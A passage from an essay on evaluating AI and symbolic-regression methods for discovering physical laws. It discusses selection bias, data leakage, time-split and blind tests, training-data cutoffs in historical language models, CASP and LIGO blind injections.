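| 10 | 65% | 0.28 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.22 |

A reader who assumes the team made only one attempt will arrive at 0.70, when the right figure may be 0.22. If the team had reported one success and nineteen failures, the same work would have been strong evidence against the method.

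Real configurations are seldom independent. Ten seeds will all fail if the list of operations lacks one that the law needs, so twenty attempts may give much less than an 88 percent chance of at least one success. The winning configuration may also really be better than the others, and then the team has learned something useful about the settings. The team can check this by running the winner on laws that were not used to choose it. If its true success rate is only 10 percent, it has less than a 1 percent chance of recovering three or more of five new laws.

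Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured both luck and real improvement on a different task, sorting cases into two classes. The experiments used 2,047 datasets and a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choosing the best of ten configurations by their results on the test data raised the reported score in 92 percent of the datasets, and by 0.04 on average. Choosing the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045 in one experiment and by 0.016 in another. On samples of 10,000 cases, the gain from choosing seeds almost vanished, while the gain from choosing configurations was still 0.039. Roth attributes the gain that remains in large samples to real differences between the configurations.

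Knowing the answer makes the problem worse, because a team can keep adjusting until the law appears and then stop. This can happen without dishonesty. People look for a mistake in the code when the formula comes out wrong, and may well find one and fix it, but they have no reason to look when it comes out right, so a mistake that happens to help can stay.

Researchers also choose what counts as a recovery. Kahlmeyer and colleagues note that algebra software fails to recognize some correct formulas, so checking with it gives a lower bound on the recovery rate. Comparing numerical values gives an upper bound. Either check is defensible if the researchers choose it beforehand.

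### A plus or a minus sign

A very small choice can decide which law a program finds. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published a program that searched motion data for laws, and claimed it needed no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) disputed this in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*. They proved that the published scoring formula for systems with more than two variables gives every candidate law the same score, then tried to work out what the program had actually used.

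The simplest case of their reconstruction is a weight on a spring, with position x and velocity v, in units that make its acceleration −x. The program favors a formula f if

(−x) · ∂f/∂v ± v · ∂f/∂x = 0

where ∂f/∂v is the rate at which f changes with v. With the plus sign, v² + x² satisfies the condition, since −2xv + 2xv = 0. This is twice the weight's energy. With the minus sign, v² − x² satisfies it instead. This is twice the Lagrangian, another function from which physicists derive equations of motion. So a researcher who knows which of the two textbook answers to expect can pick the sign that produces it. On an unknown system, nothing would indicate which sign to use.

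Hillar and Sommer conclude that classical physics was built into the scoring. This is less convincing for a single weight, because with the plus sign the condition only requires f to stay constant over time. It requires more for systems with several moving parts. The journal *Science* rejected their comment, and their account of the scoring is partly guesswork because the published formula couldn't have worked.

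### Evidence from nearby research

No study seems to have measured either bias for rediscoveries. Nobody knows how many failed attempts go unreported, or how many configurations a team typically tries before it succeeds. The best evidence comes from related fields.

In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy recounts starting out optimistic about AI in physics and getting disappointing results from it. McGreivy and Hakim then reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. They looked for every article up to April 2023 that compared the speed of such a solver with that of a standard numerical method, and found 82. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster, 4 that it was slower, and 2 reported similar or mixed results.

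McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether the 76 comparisons were fair. Each had to compare the methods at the same accuracy or the same running time, and had to use an efficient standard method. Sixty of the 76 (79 percent) broke at least one of these rules. They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods, which beat machine learning in seven. In one of the other three, the speedup from machine learning fell from the reported 1,000 times to 7 times. They invited the articles' authors to point out errors and changed six verdicts in response.

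In a separate sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both positive and negative ones, and none mentioned only negative ones.

McGreivy and Hakim also compared the 76 articles with 60 about a type of solver that specialists know to be slower than standard methods. The relative speed appeared in the abstracts of 80 percent of the 76 articles and 8 percent of the 60. This gap exaggerates the bias, because the 76 included only articles that compared speeds. But only 7 of the 60 gave the relative speed anywhere, although most of the 60 were about making these solvers faster. This suggests that teams leave out comparisons they would lose.

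These percentages don't carry over directly to law extraction, because the review left out methods that infer equations from data, including SINDy, the method that struggled with the falling balls. But the incentives are similar, since a team that develops a method usually also chooses the test and decides what to report. In law extraction, the equivalent of a weak standard method is an easy law that poor methods would also recover.

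Leakage, another source of inflated results, occurs when a model benefits from information that it wouldn't have in real use. For example, one model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together had found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers.

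These totals are a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews examined the papers but not their code. They can't be used to estimate how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found errors. The share of affected papers varied widely, from 18 of 122 in a review of neuroimaging to 156 of 171 in a review of legal research. In their own study of civil war prediction, Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in every paper that claimed a clear advantage for complex models over an older statistical method, and the advantage disappeared once they corrected it.

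When developers test a method on a law they already know, that knowledge can leak into the method through their choices. Holding back data doesn't prevent this. Lemos and colleagues held back three years of data, but the planets obeyed the same law in those years, so the check couldn't reveal whether knowledge of the law had influenced the design.

Readers can't always detect selection from published results either. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) proves that some kinds of selective publication produce exactly the same pattern of test statistics as honest reporting would if the true effects were different. From those statistics alone, nobody can put an upper limit on how much selection has distorted the results. Selection is even harder to detect among successful rediscoveries, because most of the papers report a single success. AI systems that do research learn from the same literature,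 and *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that they will learn too little about how ideas fail if it includes too few failed experiments.

### "One success is enough"

Developers can reply that they only wanted to show that something is possible, which takes one success. If a program recovered Newton's law on the twentieth configuration, then it can recover the law, even if the first nineteen failed. The modest conclusions about the solar-system study therefore still hold: the code works, the method can represent the law, and some settings find it in these data. The phrase "a proof of principle" is also justified, at least when the principle is that such a recovery can happen.

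Even a claim only that a method can rediscover a law requires some idea of how many attempts were made, because a program that strings symbols together at random will eventually produce Newton's law too. But chance can't explain a success in twenty attempts when the search has a hundred million formulas to choose from, so the defense is sound for most serious demonstrations.

It doesn't protect claims about how often the method works, whether it works without expert adjustment, or how it compares with a rival. If two methods each recover a law 10 percent of the time, and the developers of one try twenty configurations of it but only one of the rival, their method has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once and the rival has a 10 percent chance. A reader would probably see that one method found the law and the other didn't, although the two are equally good.

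### What the remedies can fix

The most direct remedy is to report every run. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, set out to compare 25 symbolic regression methods on 24 datasets, half of which concern known scientific relationships such as Kepler's and Hubble's. They ran the experiments 30 times on each dataset, with a different fixed seed each time, and plot the share of runs that reach each level of accuracy rather than giving only a best score. For most of the methods, an automatic search chose the settings by comparing how well the options fitted the training data. Someone looking for an unknown law could choose settings in the same way.

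This is close to what the premise about fair reporting requires, but the plots show how well the formulas fit, not whether they are right. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, which discusses the same benchmarking project, says that its planned software analysis of the equations wasn't possible, so it presents them in raw form.

Another remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they have results. Some journals go further and accept a study based on its plan, a format called a Registered Report. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 96 percent of 152 standard psychology papers but only 44 percent of 71 Registered Reports. Some of the difference may arise because researchers choose the format for riskier ideas, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. McGreivy and Hakim recommend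 Registered Reports for machine learning too.

Preregistration is weaker protection for a rediscovery than for a psychology experiment. Psychologists usually have to recruit people before they have any data, whereas anyone can download the planets' positions and try a method privately before registering a plan. Freezing the method's settings has the same weakness if the developers first tuned them on the law used in the test. The frozen settings need to be tested on laws that the developers have never tried, and outsiders have to trust the developers' word that they haven't tried them.

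Outsiders can remove the need for trust by setting the test themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that participants in modeling contests never see the test data, while researchers usually have the whole dataset as they build their models. McGreivy and Hakim would like funders to pay for challenge problems that are unsolved, or extremely tedious to solve by standard methods, and whose answers people can verify. Both conditions are hard to meet in law extraction, because a law is usually hard to verify unless it is already known.

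### A study with locked predictions

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, July 2026) combines several of these remedies. Zhang gave three language models plain descriptions of how objects behave in an unfamiliar world and asked them for the rules. In one world, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration (F = mv), so a block reaches full speed as soon as someone pushes it and stops as soon as they let go. Another world follows Aristotle's mechanics, and in the third, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 percent a second. The models then had to restate their rules precisely, use them to make predictions, and look for errors in their own work.

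Before the main trials, Zhang put the prompts, pass criteria, scoring scripts and predicted results for each world into a file and recorded its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. Changing even one character changes the hash, so nobody can relax a criterion later without the change being detectable. Two AI judges, from the Claude and GPT families, scored every answer. If they disagreed on more than 25 percent of the answers for a world, a human decided the disputed cases. This happened for all three worlds.

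Zhang reports all 45 trials, five for each model in each world. The models passed 6 of 15 trials in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in the decaying one. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed one of its five trials in the F = mv world and reverted to Newton's second law in the other four. If Zhang had reported only the passing trial, it would have served as a demonstration that the model can find the rule.

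The locked file also preserved a wrong prediction. Zhang had predicted that the most common mistake in the decaying world would be to assume that a hidden quantity such as energy was draining away. Only one of the eight failures to find the rules was of this kind. In four, the model didn't see that everything decays at the same rate. The idea of hidden energy was later the main source of 23 wrong answers among 60 numerical predictions. If Zhang's prediction had been vaguer, or written afterwards, it would have been easy to count those errors as support for it.

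The test changed despite preregistration. For the F = mv and Aristotelian worlds, the main results come from a second locked round, whose prompt also asked for as few rules as possible and for the links between them. More trials passed with the new prompt. But the first round is still on record with its own hash, so readers can see that there were two rounds.

The human audit was necessary because locked criteria don't guarantee consistent scoring. In the first audited rounds, the Claude judge agreed with the human on 10 of 12 disputed cases in the F = mv world but on only 3 of 17 in Aristotle's world, where the GPT judge did much better. In the decaying world, the GPT judge sometimes failed answers for forbidden words they didn't contain. A researcher who chose a judge after seeing the scores could have influenced the result considerably.

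The precautions leave gaps. A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone locked it, but someone could have tried the models before then. The human looked only at cases where the judges disagreed, so any mistake that both judges made would have gone uncorrected. Zhang also knew the rules of all three worlds while preparing the test, which is unavoidable when the person who sets a test also runs it.

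## Time-split and blind tests

Locking the predictions in a file stops testers from changing the rules later, but testers who know the answer may already have shaped the test around it. Stronger designs hide the answer from the method, the people running it, or everyone.

King ranks rediscovery as the weakest of three test designs, because the answer may have been in the training data, the literature or the design of the test. In a time-split test, which is stronger, testers give the method only information available before a certain date and score it on later findings. The strongest is a prospective test, in which nobody knows the answer when the testers record the method's output. King also recommends that they record the question, the available information, the settings and the human contributions, and then let an independent experiment, observation or proof decide whether the output is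 correct.

A blind test falls between a time-split test and a prospective one. Someone knows the answer but hides it from the people who run the method.

| Design | Who has the answer during the test | What the design adds to the calibration argument |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery | Everyone | Nothing by itself |
| Time-split test | The testers, but not the method | An unreliable method is more likely to fail, because it can't look up the answer |
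| Blind test | Only the organizers | Failures are harder to hide, and people have to judge the output as they would in real use |
| Prospective test | Nobody | The test cases are themselves unknown cases |

### Compounds that chemists have not made yet

Drug companies use programs that predict from a molecule's structure how strongly it will act on a target in the body. Developers often test such a program on a random sample of compounds they left out of its training. But chemists make compounds in series of similar molecules. If a company has measured 20 series of 50 compounds each and sets aside a random fifth, each test compound has about 40 similar compounds in the training data, and a program can do well by copying their values. It will have no similar compounds to copy from when the chemists start a new series.

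In 2013 Robert Sheridan, a chemist at the drug company Merck, compared several ways of splitting such data. Random splits overestimated how well the programs would perform, while leaving out whole classes of compounds underestimated it. Training on compounds measured before a certain date and testing on later ones gave results closer to those of prospective prediction. The time split works well here because it imitates real use, in which the company applies the program to the next compounds its chemists make. The company can soon measure how well those compounds work.

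Time splits are harder to score when nobody checks every prediction. King describes how Don Swanson noticed in 1986 that some medical papers linked thicker blood to Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers turn white and numb in the cold, and that others showed fish oil thins blood. No paper had connected the two findings, so Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment. A small controlled trial published three years later found that it helped some patients.

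Developers of programs that search the literature for new links often give the programs only papers from before a certain date, then count how many of the proposed links appear in later papers. This test counts a correct link as a mistake if nobody investigated it, and it may count a false one as a success if many people wrote about it.

*Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) shows how easily later information can enter a time-split test. Six language models predicted which drug targets would go into trials for which diseases. When they received evidence from a present-day database, five of the six clearly beat a baseline built from trial history. But for most of the correct pairs, that evidence included a trial registered after the prediction date. Without the leaked evidence, the models stayed close to the baseline. Even without leaks, the test measures only how well a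 model predicts which trials people will start, not which drugs will work.

### Models that have read the answer

Testers can keep a current language model from relying on memory by using only papers published after its training ended. When *InquiTree* (2026) did this, every model except DeepSeek-R1 performed worse than on earlier papers. The models may have relied on memory for the earlier papers, but *FIRE-Bench* (2026) warns that a paper's date is an imperfect guide to what a model has read, and that later tasks may also be harder. It therefore compares earlier and later tasks of similar difficulty.

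Testers can also disguise an old discovery by replacing its names with arbitrary ones. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a test in which a language model had to say which of two competing explanations reinterpreted the accepted theory. The test used three historical cases and two invented ones. The model was right 87 percent of the time when it saw the real names and 48 percent when it saw arbitrary ones. Guessing would give 50 percent.

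The disguise failed for relativity. The model got that case right every time, apparently because it recognized the expression 1/√(1 − v²) even with the symbols renamed. Testing whether a model could have discovered relativity therefore requires one that has never read about it.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested such a test several times. In Perrigo's interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), he asked whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. According to the transcript in Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025), he later proposed giving a system a knowledge cutoff of 1901 to see if it could find special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. In February 2026 he suggested a cutoff of 1911 for general relativity, according to Zhang,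 a reporter for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

The choice of cutoff year affects how much of the discovery is left for the model to make. By 1911 Einstein had published his theory of special relativity, his idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and a first calculation of how gravity bends light. A model with that cutoff could have read all of this, so it would be finishing work that Einstein had begun. The remaining mathematics was still very hard, and, as Zahavy argues, there were almost no unexplained data to guide the model.

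In separate work, five researchers designed a protocol called the Einstein Test. Developers first submit their system's design and training procedure. A committee then picks a historical breakthrough that the system hasn't seen and assembles what people knew before it, which the developers may use for training. The testers explain the unsolved problems of the time without pointing out facts that only later proved important.

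When the system requests an experiment, a team of experts supplies the results if the experiment was possible at the time. The run ends when the system reports that it has finished, persists with a wrong answer or gives up. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

Choosing the breakthrough after the developers have submitted their design is an improvement, because they can't tune the system to that discovery. But the people who explain the problem and decide which experiments were possible still know what was discovered. Even telling a system to think about the behavior of light tells it where to look, which physicists at the time had to decide for themselves.

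A test made only of breakthroughs also has no negative controls. In the 1840s, astronomers correctly explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, Neptune, but the same kind of explanation failed for Mercury, whose orbit required a new theory of gravity. A system that proposed a new theory of gravity for every anomaly would be right about Mercury but wrong about Uranus, so a fair test should include both.

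### A model that stops at 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a version of this test with Machina Mirabilis, a language model with 3.3 billion parameters. He trained it on text from before 1900 and hoped it would come up with quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. According to Zhang, who relays a report in *Nature*, the prompts described phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Hla also gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a person in a closed elevator can't tell whether the elevator is at rest on Earth or accelerating through space.

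One of the more intriguing answers, about the photoelectric effect, suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the light quanta Einstein proposed in 1905. The model usually failed, though, and tended to imitate the phrasing of old physics texts without explaining how the phenomena were related.

Even the good answers depended heavily on hindsight. Physicists in 1900 had many puzzles to choose from, but Hla already knew that the photoelectric effect would turn out to be important. The elevator prompt used more hindsight, because Einstein developed that line of thought after 1900 as part of the discovery. People also had to pick the promising answers out of many poor ones, and a reader in 1900 would have had little reason to single out the sentence about pulses.

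Modern ideas could also have entered through training. A model trained only to continue old text needs further training to answer questions. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues note in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) that Hla's model was trained for this on answers that modern language models had written freely.

### Leaks past the cutoff

Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult even for teams that make it a priority. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on English text from before 1931. They report that it still contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although they call such models "contamination-free by construction". An earlier, smaller version clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency.

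Later knowledge can get in through books misdated in the catalog or old books with modern introductions. Levine and colleagues built a filter to catch anachronisms, but it missed some. They also found that modern AI programs for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserted modern facts. To teach talkie to hold a conversation, they used one Claude model to rate its answers and another to generate practice dialogues with it. After this training, the smaller version answered in listicles.

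Luo and colleagues took more precautions with TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. To teach it to answer questions, they used responses containing only words from a historical source passage and a short list of common function words. A modern model still wrote some of the questions, which people then checked.

They tested several such models on historical events from 1700 to 2025. The table gives the share of events for which a model could add correct information to the description in the question, whether or not it got the year right.

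| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Hla's model | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because these models also fail to recall most of the events they were supposed to learn. TypewriterLM recalled about a fifth of the earlier events. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, its training text may have covered about 3 percent of the later ones (0.6/20.3). The same calculation for talkie gives a little under 2 percent. These estimates are crude, and a few correct answers may have been guesses, but they suggest that a model can have a lower leakage score simply because it recalls less.

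Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to an error in how they dated their sources. For journals and other series, the catalog date could be the year the series began, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 could be included. This especially matters for the Einstein test because physicists publish discoveries in long-running journals, and a single leaked volume explaining relativity could invalidate the test even if the average leakage rate is low.

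Both teams also measured their models' surprise at descriptions of events from different years, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. Surprise rose around or after the cutoff, as expected if the training text didn't cover later events. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which applies a similar test to models of classical Chinese, finds that surprise also rises in models whose training text didn't stop at the cutoff, including one trained on a collection that contained the test text. So the rise is some evidence that a cutoff worked, but it can't rule out leaks.

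### What a small model's failure shows

Hla's model failed most of its physics prompts, but it would probably have failed almost any hard physics problem. Luo and colleagues gave the model's base version multiple-choice science questions from school exams. It answered 37 percent of the easier set correctly and 24 percent of the harder set, where guessing would score about 25 percent. Qwen3-4B, a modern model of similar size, scored 77 and 52 percent on the same sets.

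Modern wording accounts for part of that gap. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the questions of a separate common-sense test in the style of the 1800s, the score of Hla's model rose from 32 to 36 percent, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66 to 54 percent. Still, a model near chance on school science was very unlikely to derive relativity, whether or not larger models could.

The likelihood ratio makes the same point. Suppose that if language models can make such discoveries when they are large enough, a model this small still has a 99 percent chance of failing, and that if they can't, it is certain to fail. Its failure then divides the odds that large models can do it by only about 1.01. (Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed to find general relativity.)

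Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on old text that didn't mention digital computers could learn to write Python from a few examples. The correct programs were all one line long or small changes to the examples, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign to decode a cipher, but the success rate rose slowly with model size.

This approach is limited because there is only so much old text and much of it is badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30 percent as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. People now use far stronger models for research, but the training data for those models already includes the discoveries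 they would be tested on. A success by a model trained on old text would therefore be good evidence that this kind of training can lead to discoveries, but weaker evidence about any particular model in use today, because the test would have been run on a different model.

### Protein structures under seal

Blind tests avoid this problem because the answer is too new to be in any model's training data. The best-known example is CASP, a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which John Moult and colleagues have run every two years since 1994. The organizers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have just worked out or soon will, and release only each protein's sequence of amino acids, the units it is made of. Teams submit their predictions before the shapes become public. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the actual shapes, without knowing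 which team made which prediction.

A common score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a meter) of their measured positions, P₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 on all the proteins and 87 on the hardest ones, for which it had no similar known structure to copy. Two years earlier, the best median on the hardest proteins had been about 60.

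King counts CASP as a prospective test, although a laboratory already knows the shape of some of the proteins. The teams don't know it, so they can't adjust their settings until the right shape appears. They may submit several predictions for a protein, but they have to say which one they consider best, as a user would. The organizers receive the bad predictions as well as the good ones.

CASP measures accuracy on proteins whose shapes laboratories can determine and have chosen to study. Proteins with no stable shape seldom appear, so a high score is weak evidence of accuracy on them. This matters because, as King notes, DeepMind has since released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, most of which nobody has measured. Biologists can still compare a new protein with the tested ones, for example by its length or by how many related sequences are known, but nobody has a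 similar way to tell how long an unknown law is.

A contest like CASP for law extraction would need a steady supply of unpublished laws. Laboratories routinely determine new protein structures, but they rarely find new laws, and someone who found one might not want to give the data to a contest before publishing.

### A false signal in the detectors

In September 2010, the two LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy recorded what looked like a gravitational wave from two very dense objects spiraling together. Nobody had directly detected such a wave before. The teams' analysts found the signal within minutes, spent about six months checking it and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. At a meeting in March 2011, the leaders revealed that a few colleagues had secretly created the signal by moving the detectors' mirrors as a wave would have done. Everyone had known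 that a fake signal might be added, but the analysts didn't know whether this one was real.

Weber's critics had also sent artificial pulses into their detectors, but they knew when the pulses came. The secret signal tested more of the procedure, including whether hundreds of people would notice it, agree on what it was and be willing to publish, so a team with excellent detectors could still have failed by being too cautious.

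Finding one injected signal doesn't show how often a team would report a wave that isn't there. The LIGO and Virgo teams estimated this separately by shifting one detector's record in time relative to another's, so that any remaining matches had to be accidental. They calculated that noise would produce a match as good as the injected signal's about once in 7,000 years. The shifted records were negative controls, like shuffled data in symbolic regression.

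The test was also limited to a kind of signal that the teams expected. The organizers calculated its shape from general relativity, and the analysts were searching for shapes calculated in the same way. Passing therefore didn't show that they would notice a wave of an unexpected form. Since physicists had good independent reasons to trust the theory, this was a reasonable way to prepare for the real signal that arrived in September 2015. (One of the first things the teams did then was to make sure that nobody had injected it.)

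Researchers could run a similar test with laws. A colleague could hide a dataset that follows an invented law, and a few shuffled datasets, among a team's unsolved ones. The team would decide which formulas to believe without knowing which datasets were tests. This would measure how well the whole procedure works, including the choice among formulas, but only for the kinds of law the colleague thought to invent.

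### Discoveries that people went on to make

Time-split tests also have a weakness that better filtering can't fix. Examiners can score a method only on discoveries that people later made, and people tend to make the easier ones first.

The earlier example of short and long laws shows how much this can matter. In that example, 100 short laws and 400 long ones were unknown, and the method recovered 95 percent of short laws and 10 percent of long ones. Suppose that over the next twenty years people find half of the unknown short laws and 5 percent of the unknown long ones. A time-split test on these discoveries would contain 50 short laws and 20 long ones.

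| Laws | Short | Long | Method's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before the split | 400 | 100 | 78% |
| Found in the next twenty years | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Still unknown after that | 50 | 380 | 20% |

The time-split test stops the method from using later knowledge, but its score is nearly as misleading as the score from an ordinary test on known laws. The drug companies avoid most of this error because they measure the new compounds whether or not the program did well on them.

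*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) considers the possibility that AI systems could rediscover withheld theories but not produce comparable advances in the real world. It suggests that the remaining theories might be too complicated or too hard to test, in which case the systems might not be the main obstacle. That is possible, and it would also mean that the withheld theories were a poor sample of the undiscovered ones.

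Only prospective tests avoid choosing from discoveries that people have already made. Their sample can still be biased if researchers follow up only the most promising predictions, or score only the problems that someone solves within a few years. To prevent this, researchers would have to choose the problems beforehand and report the unresolved ones too.

Such tests are also slow, since each might take years of experiments. Even if a method passed ten independent prospective tests out of ten, its true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For now, the closest thing to a series of prospective tests is the record of what happened to laws that programs proposed as new.

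## What became of laws proposed as new

If success on known laws predicts success on unknown ones, methods that passed rediscovery tests should have gone on to propose new laws that held up. But their records can look good or bad depending on what people count.

### Rules for counting

A proposal is new only if nobody had published the relation before the program returned it, which excludes the well-known laws that BACON found. It is a law only if it gives an explicit relation that should hold beyond the data it came from. A formula that summarizes one simulation or a discovery about a single gene may be useful without being a law.

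To confirm a proposed relation, people other than its proposers should test it on new cases where it could fail. Citations and practical use are not enough. An engineer can use a formula to decide which materials to study next without ever finding out whether its predictions were right.

The count should also be divided by the total number of proposals the method has made, including those its developers dropped. Untested proposals are neither successes nor failures. Suppose a method has made 20 proposals, of which other people have confirmed 12, refuted 5 and not tested 3. Its success rate is then between 60 and 75 percent, depending on how many of the 3 untested proposals are correct.

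### A formula for dark matter

Besides comparing their networks' signals with the true forces in eight simulations, Cranmer and colleagues recorded whether symbolic regression then recovered the force law.

| Training method | Force laws recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 of 8 |
| As many signals as the force has dimensions | 8 of 8 |
| Penalty that pushes unneeded signals toward zero | 6 of 8 |
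| Penalty on signals that depart from a standard bell curve | 4 of 8 |

The team recovered all eight only by telling the network how many dimensions the force had. They didn't know the equivalent number for dark matter, so they used the penalty that had recovered six. The relevant success rate for their new formula is therefore six out of eight, and that rate was measured only on particles obeying simple force laws.

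The new formula predicts the overdensity of each clump of dark matter, or halo, meaning how much denser than average the matter around it is. From 215,854 halos in one simulation, the method produced

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where δᵢ is the overdensity of halo i, the M's are masses, rᵢⱼ is the distance to a neighbor j, and the C's are fitted constants. Its average error was 0.088. A simpler formula that scientists had designed by hand, which adds up the masses of all halos within 20 units of distance, had an error of 0.121.

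The two formulas are more alike than they look. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so a neighbor's influence drops sharply at a certain distance. If a neighbor at that distance counts for half the maximum, one 20 percent closer counts for about 99 percent, and one 20 percent farther away for about 2 percent. The new formula therefore also adds up the halos within a certain distance. Some of its advantage may come simply from fitting that distance to the data.

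To test whether the formula would hold beyond the data used to find it, the team withheld the densest fifth of the halos and repeated the whole procedure. They got a formula of the same form. Its error on the withheld halos was 0.089, compared with 0.142 for the network it came from. But the withheld halos came from the same simulation as the others. That simulation was part of a public collection, so other cosmologists could easily try the formula on the other simulations in it.

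Cranmer and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that they had "discovered a new law for cosmological dark matter", though they left its interpretation to a later study. Independent tests of the formula are hard to find, and in July 2026 *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* still called it a candidate. Other cosmologists have taken up the method instead. *A universal equation to predict Ωm from halo and galaxy catalogues* (2023) combines graph networks and symbolic regression in a similar way to find a different equation, which predicts the share of matter in the universe.

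### A revised melting law

Desai and Strachan (2020), in *Parsimonious neural networks learn interpretable physical laws*, used an evolutionary search to simplify neural networks until people could read equations from them. They first simulated a particle moving under a known force and asked for its position x and velocity v one time step later. Apart from errors of at most 0.03 percent in the constants, the search returned

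x(t + Δt) = x + v·Δt + ½(F/m)·Δt²

v(t + Δt) = v + (F/m)·Δt

where F is the force at the particle's estimated halfway position. This is Newton's second law written as a recipe for taking small steps.

The search had a lot of help. Desai and Strachan supplied a network that had already learned the force at every position, and the values the search could choose for its weights included ½ and the time step. But an ordinary network with the same force information did badly on long simulations, so that information doesn't fully explain the search's success. The search also selected the force at the halfway point without being instructed to, and that choice keeps the particle's energy nearly constant.

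They then applied the method to the measured melting temperatures of 218 materials. One of the formulas it found was Lindemann's law, which dates from 1910 and relates a solid's melting temperature to the vibration of its atoms. Some of the other formulas were both simpler and more accurate on these data. The most accurate of all, though not the simplest, was

T = 11.9·θ₀ + 0.0005·θ₃ + 0.008·θ₀²/θ₁

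Here θ₀ rises with the speed of the atoms' vibrations, θ₃ is the volume per atom times the material's resistance to compression (in units of temperature), and the last term is Lindemann's law.

The rediscovery of Lindemann's law is problematic evidence for the new formulas, because the same search produced both and scored other formulas above the law. If the law is the right answer, the method ranked wrong formulas higher. If the scores are right, the law is not the best answer, and finding it doesn't show that the method picks the best.

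The comparison also unfairly favored the new formulas, because the search scored its candidates partly by their error on the test materials. That error is therefore not an independent check on them. Lindemann, by contrast, chose the form of his law a century before anyone assembled these data.

Desai and Strachan couldn't explain why the most accurate formula uses resistance to compression rather than resistance to a change of shape. Algebra suggests the choice may be an accident, because two terms in the formula measure nearly the same thing. Lindemann's term simplifies to the mass of an atom times the square of the speed of sound, which depends on the material's density and both kinds of resistance. The density cancels, leaving the volume per atom times a mixture of the two resistances. When inputs overlap this much, a search can often swap one for another with little effect on the fit.

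In a Purdue University press release, *Scientists could discover physical laws faster using new machine learning technique*, Wiles (2021) wrote that the approach had "optimized" Lindemann's law. In *Exploration of Hexagonal, Layered Carbides and Nitrides as Ultra-High Temperature Ceramics*, Nykiel, Wyatt and colleagues (2025) used Lindemann's law and two of the new formulas to estimate melting temperatures for 352 predicted materials, because more accurate simulations would have taken too much computing. Strachan was also on this team. The estimates can't confirm any of the formulas, since these materials have no measured melting temperatures to compare them with.

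### Unexpected charges on dust

In *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2023; journal version 2025), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues studied real particles whose exact forces nobody knew. They floated plastic particles about a hundredth of a millimeter across in a plasma, a gas containing free electrons and ions, and filmed their motion. Three neural networks learned the forces between the particles, the forces from their surroundings and the drag of the gas. Together, the networks explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the particles' acceleration in data held back from training.

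The team fitted a standard formula for the repulsion between charges in a plasma to the network's output, rather than using symbolic regression, and used the fit to work out each particle's charge. In the usual theory, charge grows with the cube root of mass, so a particle with eight times the mass should have twice the charge. Across five experiments, the team found exponents from 0.30 to 0.80, where the theory gives 1/3. At 0.80, the heavier particle would have more than five times the charge.

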